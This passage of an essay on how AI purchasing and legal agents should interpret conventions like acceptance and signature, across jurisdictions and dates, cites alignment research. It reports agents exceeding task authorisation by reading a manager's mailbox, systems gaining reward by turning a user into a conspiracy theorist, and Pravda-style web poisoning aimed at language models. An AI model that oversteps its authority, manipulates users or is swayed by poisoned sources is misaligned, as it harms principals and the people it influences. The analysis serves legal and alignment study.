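In these tests, the newcomer joined one community, but the English company and the German provider each belong to a national business community and may also belong to the same international trade. The agent cannot learn from practice alone which of these communities should count. It could check which community's members would sanction the act, but members of all of them might. Article 9 of the CISG handles this by referring to "the particular trade concerned" and to what the parties ought to have known. A designer who adopts this solution relies on a legal rule to choose the community.

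Different people within one community follow different rules. Leibo and colleagues note that someone can make a critical joke about their own father, but a friend who agrees too eagerly may cause offence. An agent that copied the members of a community could therefore break the rules that apply to outsiders. Norms for particular roles were also harder to learn in the simulated orchard. In an experiment where new agents replaced old ones, duties that applied to one role often disappeared, partly because newcomers had few examples to watch. An AI purchasing agent may be the only one in its market, and would then have no examples.

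Some evidence suggests that people hold machines to different norms than humans. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) distinguish norms between people from norms between a person and an AI system. They cite research showing that people relax norms such as reciprocity with AI, and that expectations of AI differ between cultures. They also suggest that people may expect an AI system to be more deferential than a human.

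In a 2015 study by Bertram Malle and colleagues, people judged a human or a robot that could sacrifice one person to save several. They expected action more from the robot than from the human, and blamed the robot more for doing nothing. A supplier might forgive a busy clerk for not answering a letter, but not an agent that reads every message within seconds. This is a guess, since none of this research was on commercial agents.

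Following a community's practice can also harm some of its members. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes AI moderators that enforce a ban on slurs so rigidly that they remove minority users who have reclaimed the words. An agent that learned only from the majority could miss the minority's own practice. Leibo and colleagues accept that what people consider appropriate can be unfair or worse, and note that people once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research showing that thankless tasks at work fall disproportionately on women. An agent that learned who should take the minutes only from who usually does might keep giving the job to women.

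### Trade usage and the £40,000 letter

Suppose the German provider repairs industrial machinery. Firms in this business, in both countries, regularly confirm agreed deals by letter, and a customer who doesn't object within a few days pays the amount in the letter. If the provider's letter followed such a deal, the company's silence counts as a commitment under the practice of the trade, and the agent broke its £10,000 limit.

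If only German firms follow the practice, the CISG's test of whether a party ought to have known of it is still a good one, even though the contract is for services. The answer depends on how often the company has bought from Germany before, as does its defence under Article 10(2) of Rome I.

The company's own records may be better evidence than the habits of the trade. If the company had always corrected this provider's inaccurate letters and paid according to the rest, the two firms would have established a practice of their own. The Saskatchewan judge treated the farmer's earlier replies as evidence of such a practice.

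Practice is a poor guide to rules that people seldom enforce. German law requires a private individual's guarantee to be on paper, and no trade usage can remove that requirement. Lenders could still accept emailed guarantees for years without complaint, because nobody tests a guarantee until the borrower defaults. An agent that watched them would wrongly conclude that email is enough.

When the parties dispute a custom, German courts often go beyond observation and ask a chamber of commerce, which can survey its members. An agent can also ask. In its first email, the company's agent could have asked whether the provider treats an unanswered confirmation letter as agreement. The agent would have learned more about this provider from a clear answer than from three objections by other firms.

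## Avoiding the choice: strictest rules, shared minimums and stated purposes

Choice-of-law rules, a principal's instructions and local practice can each determine which system of conventions applies to a word like "accept". An agent's designer could instead try to avoid choosing a system. The designer could have the agent take only actions that every relevant system permits, follow a text that many countries have already agreed on, or pursue the purpose behind a convention without relying on the convention.

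### Complying with every system at once

A business with customers in New York and California can have its agent ask everyone on a call for consent before recording. Recording with everyone's consent is lawful in both states, so the agent never has to work out which state's law applies to a call.

More generally, let P(s, t) be the set of actions open to the agent that system s permits at date t. If three systems might apply, the agent chooses only from the actions that all three permit:

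P(s₁, t) ∩ P(s₂, t) ∩ P(s₃, t)

An agent that stays within this set complies even if it is wrong about which of the three governs. The method also works for goals, such as getting a guarantee signed. If a director in Munich signs a guarantee in ink on paper, it counts as signed under both English and German law. By paying for a courier to carry the document, an English supplier can avoid having to work out which law applies to her signature.

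But the set can shrink quickly. Suppose an agent manages customer records for a company that operates in three imaginary countries, each with a rule on how long to keep such records.

| Country | Rule | Periods that satisfy this rule and those above it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Keep records for at most 10 years | 0 to 10 years |
| B | Keep records for at least 2 years | 2 to 10 years |
| C | Keep records for at most 5 years | 2 to 5 years |

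Country B then raises its minimum to six years. No retention period now satisfies all three rules, although the rules in A and C have not changed. The agent cannot avoid the choice by doing nothing, because doing nothing means keeping the records.

This approach differs from following the strictest rule, though people often describe it that way. One system is at least as strict as a second if the second permits everything the first permits. By this test, C is stricter than A. But B and C can't be ranked, even under B's original rule. B permits keeping records for eight years, which C forbids, and C permits deleting them after one year, which B forbids. "Follow the stricter of B and C" therefore has no meaning, but an agent could still comply with both by keeping records for three years. Once B requires what C forbids, complying with both also becomes impossible.

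Each additional country can only remove options. If each of 20 countries permitted a random 90 per cent of the actions an agent might find useful, only about 12 per cent would be lawful in all of them (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Real laws overlap far more than random ones, so the loss would usually be smaller.

Somebody also has to decide which countries are relevant, and this raises some of the same questions that choice-of-law rules address. But listing the relevant countries is easier than picking a single law, because including one country too many often does little harm.

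### When one law forbids obeying another

In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran and reimposed secondary sanctions, which prohibit even foreign companies from trading with anyone on a US list. The list included Bank Melli Iran, a state-owned bank with a branch in Germany. The EU responded by adding the US statute to the annex of its blocking regulation, which prohibits EU businesses from complying with the foreign laws listed there unless the European Commission authorises them to because refusing would cause serious harm.

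Telekom Deutschland provided the bank with telecommunication services. Its parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half of its turnover in the United States. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended all the bank's contracts early, without giving reasons or asking the Commission for authorisation. The bank sued in Germany, where an act that breaks a statutory prohibition is generally void.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021) allows a company in Telekom's position to end such contracts without explaining why, but not in order to comply with the US sanctions. The prohibition applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything. If the evidence suggests at first sight that the company was complying with the sanctions, it has to prove otherwise.

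| What the company does | US secondary sanctions | EU blocking regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps serving the bank | Prohibited | Permitted |
| Ends the contracts to comply with the sanctions | Permitted | Prohibited without the Commission's authorisation |
| Ends the contracts for an unrelated business reason | Permitted | Permitted, but the company may have to prove its reason |

A company whose only reason for leaving is the sanctions cannot obey both laws unless the Commission authorises it to leave. Lawyers would regard a single legal system as defective if it both required and prohibited the same act, but here each system is consistent by itself, and the contradiction arises only for someone who has to obey both.

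The same termination letter can be valid or void depending on why the company sent it, so nobody can list the permitted actions by physical description alone. An agent instructed to "comply with every relevant legal system" would end the contracts because US law required it to, and its log would record that reason. The bank could then use the log, or the instruction itself, as evidence that the termination was void.

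The judgment leaves some room for compromise. A German court may annul the termination only if annulling it would not cause the company disproportionate losses, and it can consider whether the company applied for authorisation. An agent can't rely on this, because the court weighs these interests only after the agent has acted. It would do better to recognise the conflict early and alert staff who can apply to the Commission. Even waiting for an answer may breach the US sanctions, because the contracts continue in the meantime.

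UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, and the EU began restoring its own on 29 September, as Crowell & Moring's *The EU and UK Act to Implement the Iran Sanctions Snapback* (2025) reports. The EU sanctions include an asset freeze on Bank Melli, according to Mondaq, so EU law now restricts dealings with the bank too. A company can therefore probably satisfy both systems more easily than before. An agent that stored the 2021 answer could wrongly keep treating the bank as an ordinary customer.

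### A shared minimum

Countries can remove a difference between their laws by agreeing on a common text. Two firms whose sale falls under the CISG, the UN sales convention, share one set of rules on offer and acceptance, so neither has to learn the other's domestic rules. Some human rights treaties have far more members, and almost every country has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child. A designer could have an agent follow texts like these wherever it operates.

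Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" that other approaches to AI safety can supplement. A shared text could provide a lower bound that does not vary by country. Kolt and colleagues also caution that building concepts such as human rights into AI systems raises problems similar to those raised by legal concepts like intent, which assume a human actor.

A shared minimum restricts an agent much less than complying with every system does. If the minimum contains only what all countries forbid, it leaves the agent free to do anything that at least one of them permits:

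P(s₁, t) ∪ P(s₂, t) ∪ P(s₃, t)

New York lets people secretly record their own calls, so a shared minimum drawn from the laws of New York, California and Germany would not forbid it. An agent that followed only that minimum could commit a crime in California. It is therefore better to use a shared minimum alongside local law than in place of it.

### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) is the most developed proposal for having agents follow a shared text. The agents would generally obey the state that deploys them but refuse to violate a designated treaty. States could then make promises to each other about how their agents will behave, with less need for intrusive inspections. The proposal focuses on state-deployed agents and new treaties about advanced AI, but states could extend it to companies through national law.

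The treaty would be a technical limit on which goals and actions the agent accepts. The agent would have no legal duties of its own, and the state would be responsible under international law for what the agent does.

To interpret the treaty, the agent could use the rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. They also bind countries that have not joined the convention, because they are customary international law. The agent would work through the following steps:

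1. Read the treaty's terms in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose.
2. Include in that context the preamble, the annexes and any agreements the parties made in connection with the treaty.
3. Take account of later agreements between the parties, how they have applied the treaty in practice, and other relevant rules of international law that apply between them.
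4. Give a term a special meaning if the parties intended one.
5. If the meaning is still ambiguous or obscure, or the result is absurd, consult the negotiating records and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty.

If two readings remain and only one lets the treaty have its intended effect, the agent should choose that one.

States could also write special rules of interpretation into the treaty and set up a tribunal with the final say. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases, giving agents a stock of decisions to reason from.

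One objection is that shared texts contain little, because countries agree only on what all of them can accept. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) describes the Council of Europe's convention on AI as the first binding international AI treaty. The convention relies on broad principles and exempts most private-sector activity, and Hoxtell expects these exemptions to limit its effect. It would give a company's purchasing agent little guidance.

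Even the detailed CISG generally does not cover whether a contract is valid or who owns the goods after a sale. An agent with the objective "obtain a valid acceptance" would still need some country's law to define "valid".

Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that treaties for AI agents could be much longer and more specific than today's, because agents can process long documents quickly. Such a treaty could set rules for a single military base or data centre. But they concede that governments may lack the time or staff to negotiate so much detail, or may be unable to agree on it.

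Countries can also read the same text differently, and Maas and Olasunkanmi identify several ways in which their agents might do so:

- A treaty may have authoritative versions in several languages, whose meanings diverge.
- Some countries turn a treaty into a national statute, and an agent that follows the statute may interpret it by national methods. Some American courts, for example, give the elements of treaty interpretation different weight than the Vienna Convention does.
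- A state may want its agent to prefer whichever defensible reading suits that state.
- Training from human feedback can make a model favour what its user wants to hear, even without such an instruction.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agent used the Vienna rules. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis on customary international law, which depends on what states do and accept as law. The models in these experiments described the correct method for identifying it and gave plausible answers. Further questions revealed that the models had instead searched the literature generally and drawn on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit organisations.

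The third step can be manipulated because it relies on evidence of how countries apply the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi point to Pravda, a network of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. Tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. A government could flood the internet with a false record of treaty practice in the same way. An agent could guard against this by accepting only records that the parties have authenticated.

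A tribunal would reduce disagreements over meaning, since every agent would have to follow the same decisions. This is a good solution for countries that can agree on one. But the treaty and its tribunal would themselves be a convention system that the parties had chosen, so their agents would still have an index. The treaty also would not bind anyone from a country that had stayed out.

### Stating the purpose

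A principal can try to leave the convention out of an instruction by stating the convention's purpose instead. For example, under laws based on functional equivalence, whether a method counts as a signature depends on whether it identifies the signer and shows approval.

The English supplier could similarly replace "obtain a signed guarantee" with "obtain a message that identifies the director and shows that she approves these terms, and that we can later prove she sent". An agent can check each requirement without knowing what counts as a signature in any jurisdiction. The instruction would also cover methods of signing that nobody has invented yet. If the supplier mainly wants evidence of what the director agreed to, this instruction is better.

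However, the director's emailed guarantee could meet all three requirements and still be void under German law. The German paper requirement is also meant to make people think before they take on somebody else's debt. The supplier could add that purpose to the list and have the agent ask the director to type out the amount and wait a day before confirming. The email would then serve the purposes of a signature on paper, but the guarantee would still be void.

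Serving the purpose is enough only where a legislature or court has decided that it is. The Saskatchewan judge could accept a thumbs-up as a signature because the law there left room for it, but the German rule on private guarantees leaves none. Lawfare raises the related question of whether law-following agents should read rules by their text or by their purpose. An agent that always went by purpose would misapply the German rule.

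For some words, no list of purposes can remove the dependence on convention. Suppose a principal wants to own a plot of land. Describing this physically, as living on the plot and keeping others out, is not enough, because a squatter may do both. If the principal also wants to be able to sell the land and have the police remove trespassers, the description depends on what a land registry and the police will recognise, and they follow the law of the place where the land is.

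Being bound by a contract is similar. "The customer pays" describes an event that could happen without a contract, but a supplier usually also wants to be able to make an unwilling customer pay, which requires a court that will give judgment against the customer. A couple can hold a ceremony and share a home for thirty years without being married under English law, but to inherit from each other as spouses, they need a marriage that the relevant authorities recognise.

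A designer can test an instruction by asking whether the principal would be satisfied if no institution recognised the result. A supplier that wants a record of the director's approval might be satisfied, but someone who wants to own a house would not.

### Grouping laws by function

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, provide a recent attempt to compare laws by what they are for. They studied agents that go beyond what a task authorises, such as one that searches a manager's mailbox when a user has only asked it to draft a follow-up email. To relate such actions to the law, they grouped rules from the EU, mainland China, Singapore and Hong Kong by function:

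1. A language model extracted 150 provisions from eleven legal instruments. The researchers excluded 20 that were non-binding or applied only to providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems.
2. They sorted the provisions into functional categories. For example, "Data Minimisation" includes provisions from the EU, mainland China and Hong Kong on collecting no more personal data than necessary.
3. For each unauthorised action in the benchmark, a model selected up to three categories, read the provisions in them and kept at most five that were directly relevant.

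Of the 3,911 unauthorised actions, 2,525 matched at least one provision. Of the test runs with a matched action, 93.5 per cent involved provisions from at least two jurisdictions. This suggests that one instruction, such as "open only the records you need for this task", could help an agent avoid trouble in several places.

The approach worked less well beyond data collection. The researchers found matching provisions for 99.2 per cent of the actions that accessed too much data, but only 35.2 per cent of those that used an unauthorised tool. Models did the extraction and the matching, and the human audit that Cao and colleagues report covers the quality of the tasks, not these legal judgements.

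Cao and colleagues state that a match does not establish that a violation occurred or that the laws of several jurisdictions apply at once. To find out whether reading the mailbox was illegal in Hong Kong, an agent would still have to check whether Hong Kong law applied and what exceptions it contained. The categories can help an agent find relevant rules and avoid many violations, but they can't replace the rules.

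### Refusing the £40,000 letter

The English company's agent, which had a £10,000 limit, could have responded to the German provider's letter in several ways.

| Response | English law | German law, if the conditions for confirmation letters hold |
|---|---|---|
| "We accept" | Commitment | Commitment |
| No reply | Generally no commitment | Commitment |
| "Thank you, we will look into this" | Generally no commitment | Uncertain, because this may not count as an objection |
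| "We do not agree to this contract", sent the same day | No commitment | No commitment |

Only an express refusal clearly avoids a commitment under both systems, and it takes one email. The agent could keep the deal open by adding that a manager would consider the offer. Complying with both systems works well here because neither country's law requires the company to stay silent.

A shared minimum would not have helped, because the CISG does not cover this contract and the two countries have no common text on what silence means after such a letter.

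Stating the purpose would have helped if the company had chosen the right one. "Make sure we never owe more than £10,000 without approval" still depends on the law, because owing money is a legal status. But the company could have written, "Never leave a supplier with reason to believe that we have agreed to pay more than £10,000 without approval." An agent with this instruction could see that the provider believed it had a £40,000 contract and would keep believing so unless the agent replied. The agent would have had a reason to reply without knowing any German law. The habits of the trade still partly determine what gives a supplier reason to believe something, but a clear refusal leaves little doubt in any trade.

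A refusal prevents a commitment only if the agent has not already made one. If the agent had accepted the £40,000 price in an earlier email saying "that works for us", a contract could already have existed under both English and German law before the letter arrived, and refusing to perform it could be a breach. The agent therefore has to apply the same caution to every message in the negotiation, starting with its first reply about the price.

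## Rules as of which date: fixed and moving references

An instruction to read "commit" under English law specifies the convention system s in the index but not the date t, and English law in 2030 may differ from English law today. The principal can use a fixed reference, which ties the word to the rules as they stood on a stated date regardless of later changes, or a moving reference, which ties it to the rules in force whenever somebody applies the objective.

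Legislatures make the same choice when they borrow rules from elsewhere, and drafters call the two methods static and dynamic incorporation by reference. US federal agencies must use the static method when they turn a private technical standard into law, so a later edition has no legal force until the agency adopts it. In the United Kingdom, references between statutes are dynamic by default. Under the Interpretation Act 1978, an Act that mentions another Act refers to it as amended, unless the drafters intended otherwise.

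American states use both methods for income tax. New York generally follows the federal tax code as Congress changes it. California follows the code as it stood on a fixed date. For ten years that date was 1 January 2015, so taxpayers there had to use some rules that Congress had since replaced. In 2025 the legislature moved the date to 1 January 2025.

### What a fixed reference protects

With a fixed reference, an engineer can test an agent against the rules before deployment, and later changes in the law do not invalidate the results. Kolt and colleagues point out that with a moving reference, developers have to keep updating both the legal materials an agent relies on and the tests of whether it complies.

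A fixed reference also limits the power of whoever controls the rules. In 1924 an English company lent sterling to a German company under a contract governed by German law. In 1933 the new Nazi government let German debtors discharge foreign debts by paying marks to an office in Germany. The borrower did this, so the lender did not get its pounds. In *Re Helbert Wagg* (1956), an English court held that the debt no longer existed. The parties had chosen German law as it developed, so the debtor's own government could change what the debtor owed.

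Oil companies tried to prevent such changes with stabilisation clauses, which freeze the law that applies to a contract with a state. Two American companies had concessions in Libya that referred to the petroleum law in force on a stated date. After Libya nationalised the concessions, the arbitrator in *Texaco v Libya* (1977) held that the clause bound Libya and ordered it to restore the companies' rights. The companies eventually settled for a supply of crude oil.

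The tribunal in *Kuwait v Aminoil* (1982) gave less weight to a stabilisation clause after Kuwait ended a sixty-year concession about halfway through. The majority held that a state could give up its power to nationalise only expressly and for a limited period. The same caution makes sense for an agent. A principal who wants to freeze the rules should say so expressly and set an end date, because neither the principal nor its successors can foresee what will change over sixty years.

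### Why let a reference move

Legislatures usually change laws to correct mistakes or respond to new technology, not to cheat a foreign lender. An agent with a fixed reference would keep applying rules after their repeal. If it were tied to the Japanese law of 2019, for example, it would still report a contract as soon as the other side posted an acceptance. Following an old rule can even be dangerous when people rely on a shared convention to coordinate. A driver who still followed Sweden's 1966 rules in 1968 would have met oncoming traffic.

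Kolt and colleagues see an advantage in law because its content updates "automatically" as legislatures enact, amend and repeal statutes. An objective that refers to current law changes with those statutes, but the model's knowledge does not. A model whose training ended in 2025 may therefore miss a 2026 statute and apply the wrong version of the law. Kolt and colleagues suggest comparing how quickly different technical methods can respond to new law. A developer can rewrite a system prompt within hours, but retraining a model takes much longer. They add that an update may have to lift a restriction as well as impose one.

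Dynamic incorporation also raises a problem of authority. Some American courts have held that a state legislature cannot adopt another body's future rules, because that would give away its own power to make law. Similarly, a principal who writes "current German law" agrees to rules that nobody has written yet. One way to limit this risk is to freeze the reference temporarily, as New York did after Congress cut taxes in March 2020. The state fixed its personal income tax law's reference to the federal tax code at 1 March 2020 for about two years, then let it move again.

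### Old words and new cases

Judges face this choice most openly with constitutions, which can stay in force for centuries. Originalists give the words the meaning they had when they were adopted, while other lawyers hold that the meaning can develop. Canada's constitution of 1867 provided for the appointment of "qualified persons" to the Senate. In 1928 the Supreme Court of Canada held that women were not eligible, because lawmakers in 1867 would not have understood the phrase to include them. A year later, in *Edwards v Canada*, the Privy Council in London reversed the decision and compared the constitution to a living tree.

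Originalists object that judges who update a text take over a decision that belongs to voters, who can amend it. Their opponents reply that amendment is often so difficult that voters would remain bound by the choices of earlier generations. This reply is weak for an agent's instructions, because a principal can usually rewrite them in minutes. If an agent reinterprets its objective because it believes times have changed, it is making a decision that it could have referred to its principal.

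A fixed meaning can still cover new things. Justice Antonin Scalia, a leading originalist, wrote the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Kyllo v United States* (2001), which held that pointing a thermal camera at a house was a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791. English judges likewise found that typing a name can count as signing a guarantee under the Statute of Frauds of 1677. A principal who fixes the rule for "signed" therefore need not list every method of signing in advance.

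The International Court of Justice's decision in *Costa Rica v Nicaragua* (2009) offers a workable test for instructions that do not indicate a date. An 1858 treaty let Costa Rica use the San Juan River for "commerce". Nicaragua argued that in 1858 this meant trade in goods, which would exclude tourist boats. The court disagreed, presuming that parties who use a general term in a treaty of unlimited duration expect its meaning to evolve. By this test, the standing instruction "comply with privacy law" is a moving reference to the law. "Get a guarantee signed as our insurer's 2024 policy requires" is a fixed reference, because it concerns one task and a dated document.

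### Four dates in one signature

A word like "signed" could refer to the rules on any of these dates:

- when the principal wrote the objective
- when the agent acted
- when the act takes effect
- when somebody judges the result

Wills show the difference between fixed and moving references clearly, because people often sign a will years before it takes effect. England's pandemic order on witnessing wills by video dates from September 2020 but covers wills signed between 31 January 2020 and 31 January 2024.

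Suppose a client told an agent in March 2020 to get her will "validly signed and witnessed". In May the agent arranged a signing that two witnesses watched by video. The client died in November, and a dispute about the will reached a court in March 2024.

| Date | Event | Was the May signing valid under the law as it then stood? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | The client writes the objective | Almost certainly not, because witnesses had to be physically present |
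| May 2020 | The agent arranges the signing | Almost certainly not, for the same reason |
| November 2020 | The client dies and the will takes effect | Yes, because the order covers wills signed since 31 January |
| March 2024 | A court judges the will | Yes, because the order still protects wills signed while it applied |

In the last row, the court has to ask how the law of March 2024 treats a signing in May 2020. By March 2024, witnesses could no longer watch a new signing by video, so someone who applied the rule for new wills to the old one would wrongly find it invalid. In CountsAs(e, Y, s, t), the date of the signing belongs to the event e, while t is the date of the body of law that the court applies to it.

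The four dates suit different questions. The client's family wants to know who inherits, so they need the law that the court will apply. But if the client had asked in June 2020 whether the agent had done its job, the answer would have been no, because the signing it had arranged was almost certainly invalid at the time. She was lucky that the government later made it valid.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, gives a reason for judging an agent's conduct by the earlier date. He compares alignment with negligence law, under which people are judged by what they could have known at the time. If people can choose the target after seeing the result, they can call almost any harmful outcome misaligned. He therefore wants evaluators to fix the target in advance. A moving reference can meet this condition if the objective specifies from the start that the law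 on the day of the act will count, but not if an auditor picks the date after reading the log.

The rules as of the date the instruction was written are the right ones when the principal wants to match a particular document, such as an insurance policy, but usually not when the principal wants something to have legal effect. A client who asks for a valid will wants one that courts will uphold, even if the rules have changed since she asked.

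### Acts and the rights that follow from them

Many acts create something that has to last, such as a lease, a licence or a person's consent. The *Island of Palmas* award of 1928 gives the classic account of how changes in law affect such acts. The arbitrator, Max Huber, had to decide whether a small island south of the Philippines belonged to the United States or the Netherlands. The United States had acquired Spain's claim, which dated from the sixteenth century, when discovery alone may have been enough to gain territory.

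Huber held that an act has to be judged by the law of its own time, so later law did not retroactively invalidate Spain's discovery. But he also held that a right continues only if it meets the conditions that the law later develops. By the nineteenth century, a state had to exercise authority over territory to keep it. The Netherlands had done so on the island and Spain had not, so Huber awarded the island to the Netherlands.

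An agent that uses stored consents faces the same two questions. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply in May 2018, companies could keep relying on an older consent only if it met the new conditions. A customer's valid consent to marketing emails in 2015 did not establish that a company could still send them in 2019.

A change in law can also strengthen an earlier agreement. The German office lease agreed by email in December 2024 did not at first bind the parties for its full five years. The legislature kept existing leases under the old rule during 2025 and moved them to the new rule at the start of 2026. The landlord could probably have ended the lease early by giving notice in the summer of 2025, but by March 2026 it was too late, although nobody had changed the lease. An agent that read only the new section of the code in 2025 would have missed the transitional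 rule and told its principal that the lease was already binding for the full five years.

### Changes that reach back

Legal systems generally presume that a new statute does not change the consequences of past acts, because people could not plan their conduct if a later statute could freely attach new liabilities to it. In *Landgraf v USI Film Products* (1994), an employee had sued over sexual harassment at work. While her appeal was pending, Congress gave victims of such harassment a right to damages. The US Supreme Court refused to apply the new right to her case because Congress had not clearly made it retroactive.

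Criminal law is stricter, because the applicable date can move only in the defendant's favour. The European Convention on Human Rights prohibits punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they did them. In *Scoppola v Italy* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights also held that if a legislature reduces a penalty before the final judgment, the defendant gets the lighter one.

Lawmakers can still change the law retroactively, as they did with the pandemic order on wills. The order helped people who had relied on video witnesses, but it did not affect estates where a court had already granted probate.

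When a legislature repeals a statute, the repeal normally affects only future conduct, so people remain liable for what they did while the statute was in force. A court that annuls a statute, however, may treat it as though it had never been valid.

The Illinois eavesdropping statute, which the state's Supreme Court struck down in March 2014, shows the difference. Annabel Melongo had secretly recorded phone calls with a court official and spent about twenty months in jail awaiting trial. The court held that the statute violated the right to free speech. In Illinois, an unconstitutional statute is void from the beginning, so the state could no longer convict anyone under it for a call they had recorded in 2013. If the legislature had repealed it instead, prosecutors could still have brought charges over old calls.

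An annulment can therefore change whether an agent's past conduct counts as lawful. Suppose an agent told to "record calls where lawful" had secretly recorded a call in Illinois in 2013. According to every source it could have consulted, this was a crime. A year later, the statute turned out never to have been valid. The principal could not be convicted under it, but would have good reason to distrust the agent, which would presumably have recorded the call even if the statute had been valid.

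Court decisions can have the same effect without annulling anything. In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham* (1991), the House of Lords held that English local councils had no power to enter into interest rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments based on different interest rates. Banks had made many such contracts with councils during the 1980s. The ruling meant that these contracts had been void from the start, although the statute had not changed. To assess an agent fairly, an auditor therefore needs a record of what the law appeared to be when the agent acted, as well as what a court later held it had been.

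### When agents help to change the rules

Agents that handle many transactions can cause legal change as well as be affected by it. The German custom on confirmation letters, for example, depends on how merchants behave. The English company's agent could have safely answered the £40,000 letter by rejecting it on the day it arrived. But if thousands of purchasing agents automatically rejected every such letter, merchants might stop reading these replies as real objections. A court that asked a chamber of commerce about the custom could then learn that merchants disregard automatic rejections, and the same reply would no longer protect the company.

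Agents can also draft bills for legislators or persuade the people they work for. Kolt and colleagues list the effect of AI participation in lawmaking as an open question. Großmann calls it "performative target shift" when an AI system changes the values by which people judge it. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists change over time as one of three core challenges for alignment.

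This is a problem for moving references. An agent rewarded for obtaining acceptances, under whatever rules apply at the time, would benefit if the practice changed so that more messages counted as acceptances. With a fixed reference, such a change would not help it meet the objective.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same difficulty for personal preferences. In standard reinforcement learning, a system chooses actions to maximise a reward assigned by a fixed function. The paper lets this function vary with θ, a person's state of mind. The system's actions can change θ, so the same action can earn different rewards depending on which θ is used to evaluate it.

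In their example, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would hate the theories at first, so the first exposure earns a reward of −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure earns +100. Showing him the theories at each of three steps therefore earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If Bob's preferences at each moment determine the reward, the best policy for any period longer than two steps is to convert him.

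Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here, but only because he began without an interest in conspiracy theories. If he had begun as a believer, the system would try to keep him one. Even if he changed his mind on his own, the system's best policy would be to change it back. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

They compare eight objectives. The third column below adds a rough counterpart for legal rules. Their paper is about preferences, but they suggest the model could also describe a group's changing norms.

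| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Counterpart for legal rules | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those at the start | Rules when the principal wrote the objective | Lock-in |
| Real-time reward | Those at that moment | Rules when the agent acts | Changing the preferences can pay |
| Final reward | Those at the end | Rules when somebody judges the result | Earlier objections count for nothing |
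| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Rules as they would have developed without the agent | Can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Current rules, but the agent may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those at that moment, looking one step ahead | Current rules, one transaction at a time | Less capable, and some influence still pays |
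| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | One version that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Every version that could come into force | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD is one of two objectives that Carroll and colleagues themselves propose. A policy qualifies only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could reach. Among the qualifying policies, the system picks one that cannot be improved under one set of preferences without getting worse under another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies.

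Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be useful. ParetoUD has another problem when applied to legal conventions, because inaction is not a neutral baseline in law. The English company's agent may have committed its principal to £40,000 by doing nothing.

An agent's incentive to change a custom also depends on how far ahead it plans. An agent that tries to complete one purchase gains nothing from shifting a custom that will take years to change, while an agent that optimises a company's purchasing over a decade might. But Carroll and colleagues show that short planning does not remove every bad incentive. A recommender that plans only one step ahead may offer clickbait because its planning leaves out the later loss of trust. Similarly, a purchasing agent could send misleading replies that close today's deals but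 make the trade's ordinary signals less reliable.

### How a fixed standard can slow change

A fixed reference removes one reason for an agent to change the rules, but the agent can still influence them. People who use an agent tied to old rules may keep to those rules longer than they otherwise would. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a related effect that concerns users' values rather than law.

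Each simulated user has a personal AI assistant. The model tracks these quantities:

- V, the user's values
- M, the assistant's picture of the user's values
- E, the values that would best suit current social conditions

The assistant updates its picture by mixing the old one with what it now observes:

M(t+1) = (1−λ)M(t) + λV(t)

The learning rate λ determines how quickly the assistant's picture of the user changes. With λ = 0.05, each new picture gives 95 per cent weight to the old picture and 5 per cent to the user's current values, so it is always somewhat outdated.

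The assistant also influences the user, with a pull of α(M−V) towards its outdated picture. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but acknowledge that this use of the term may not be standard. In practice, it measures how strongly the assistant influences the user. Experience pulls the user towards current conditions by w(E−V). Leaving out random exploration and the influence of other people, the user's values change as follows:

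V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t)−V(t)) + w(E(t)−V(t))

Suppose conditions drift by a constant amount v per step. After a while, the user and the assistant move at the same speed as the conditions but stay a constant distance behind. That distance follows in two steps:

1. The assistant's picture moves by λ(V−M) per step. In the steady state this equals v, so V−M = v/λ.
2. The user's values move by α(M−V) + w(E−V), which must also equal v. Since M−V = −v/λ, this gives w(E−V) = v + αv/λ.

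Dividing by w gives the user's steady lag:

E−V = v(1+α/λ)/w

Tomašev and colleagues obtain the same expression from a continuous version of the model. With v = 0.01, w = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the lag is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 if the assistant has no influence (α = 0). If α = 0.1, the lag is 0.1 × (1 + 0.1/0.05) = 0.3. If the assistant then learned ten times faster, with λ = 0.5, the lag would be 0.12.

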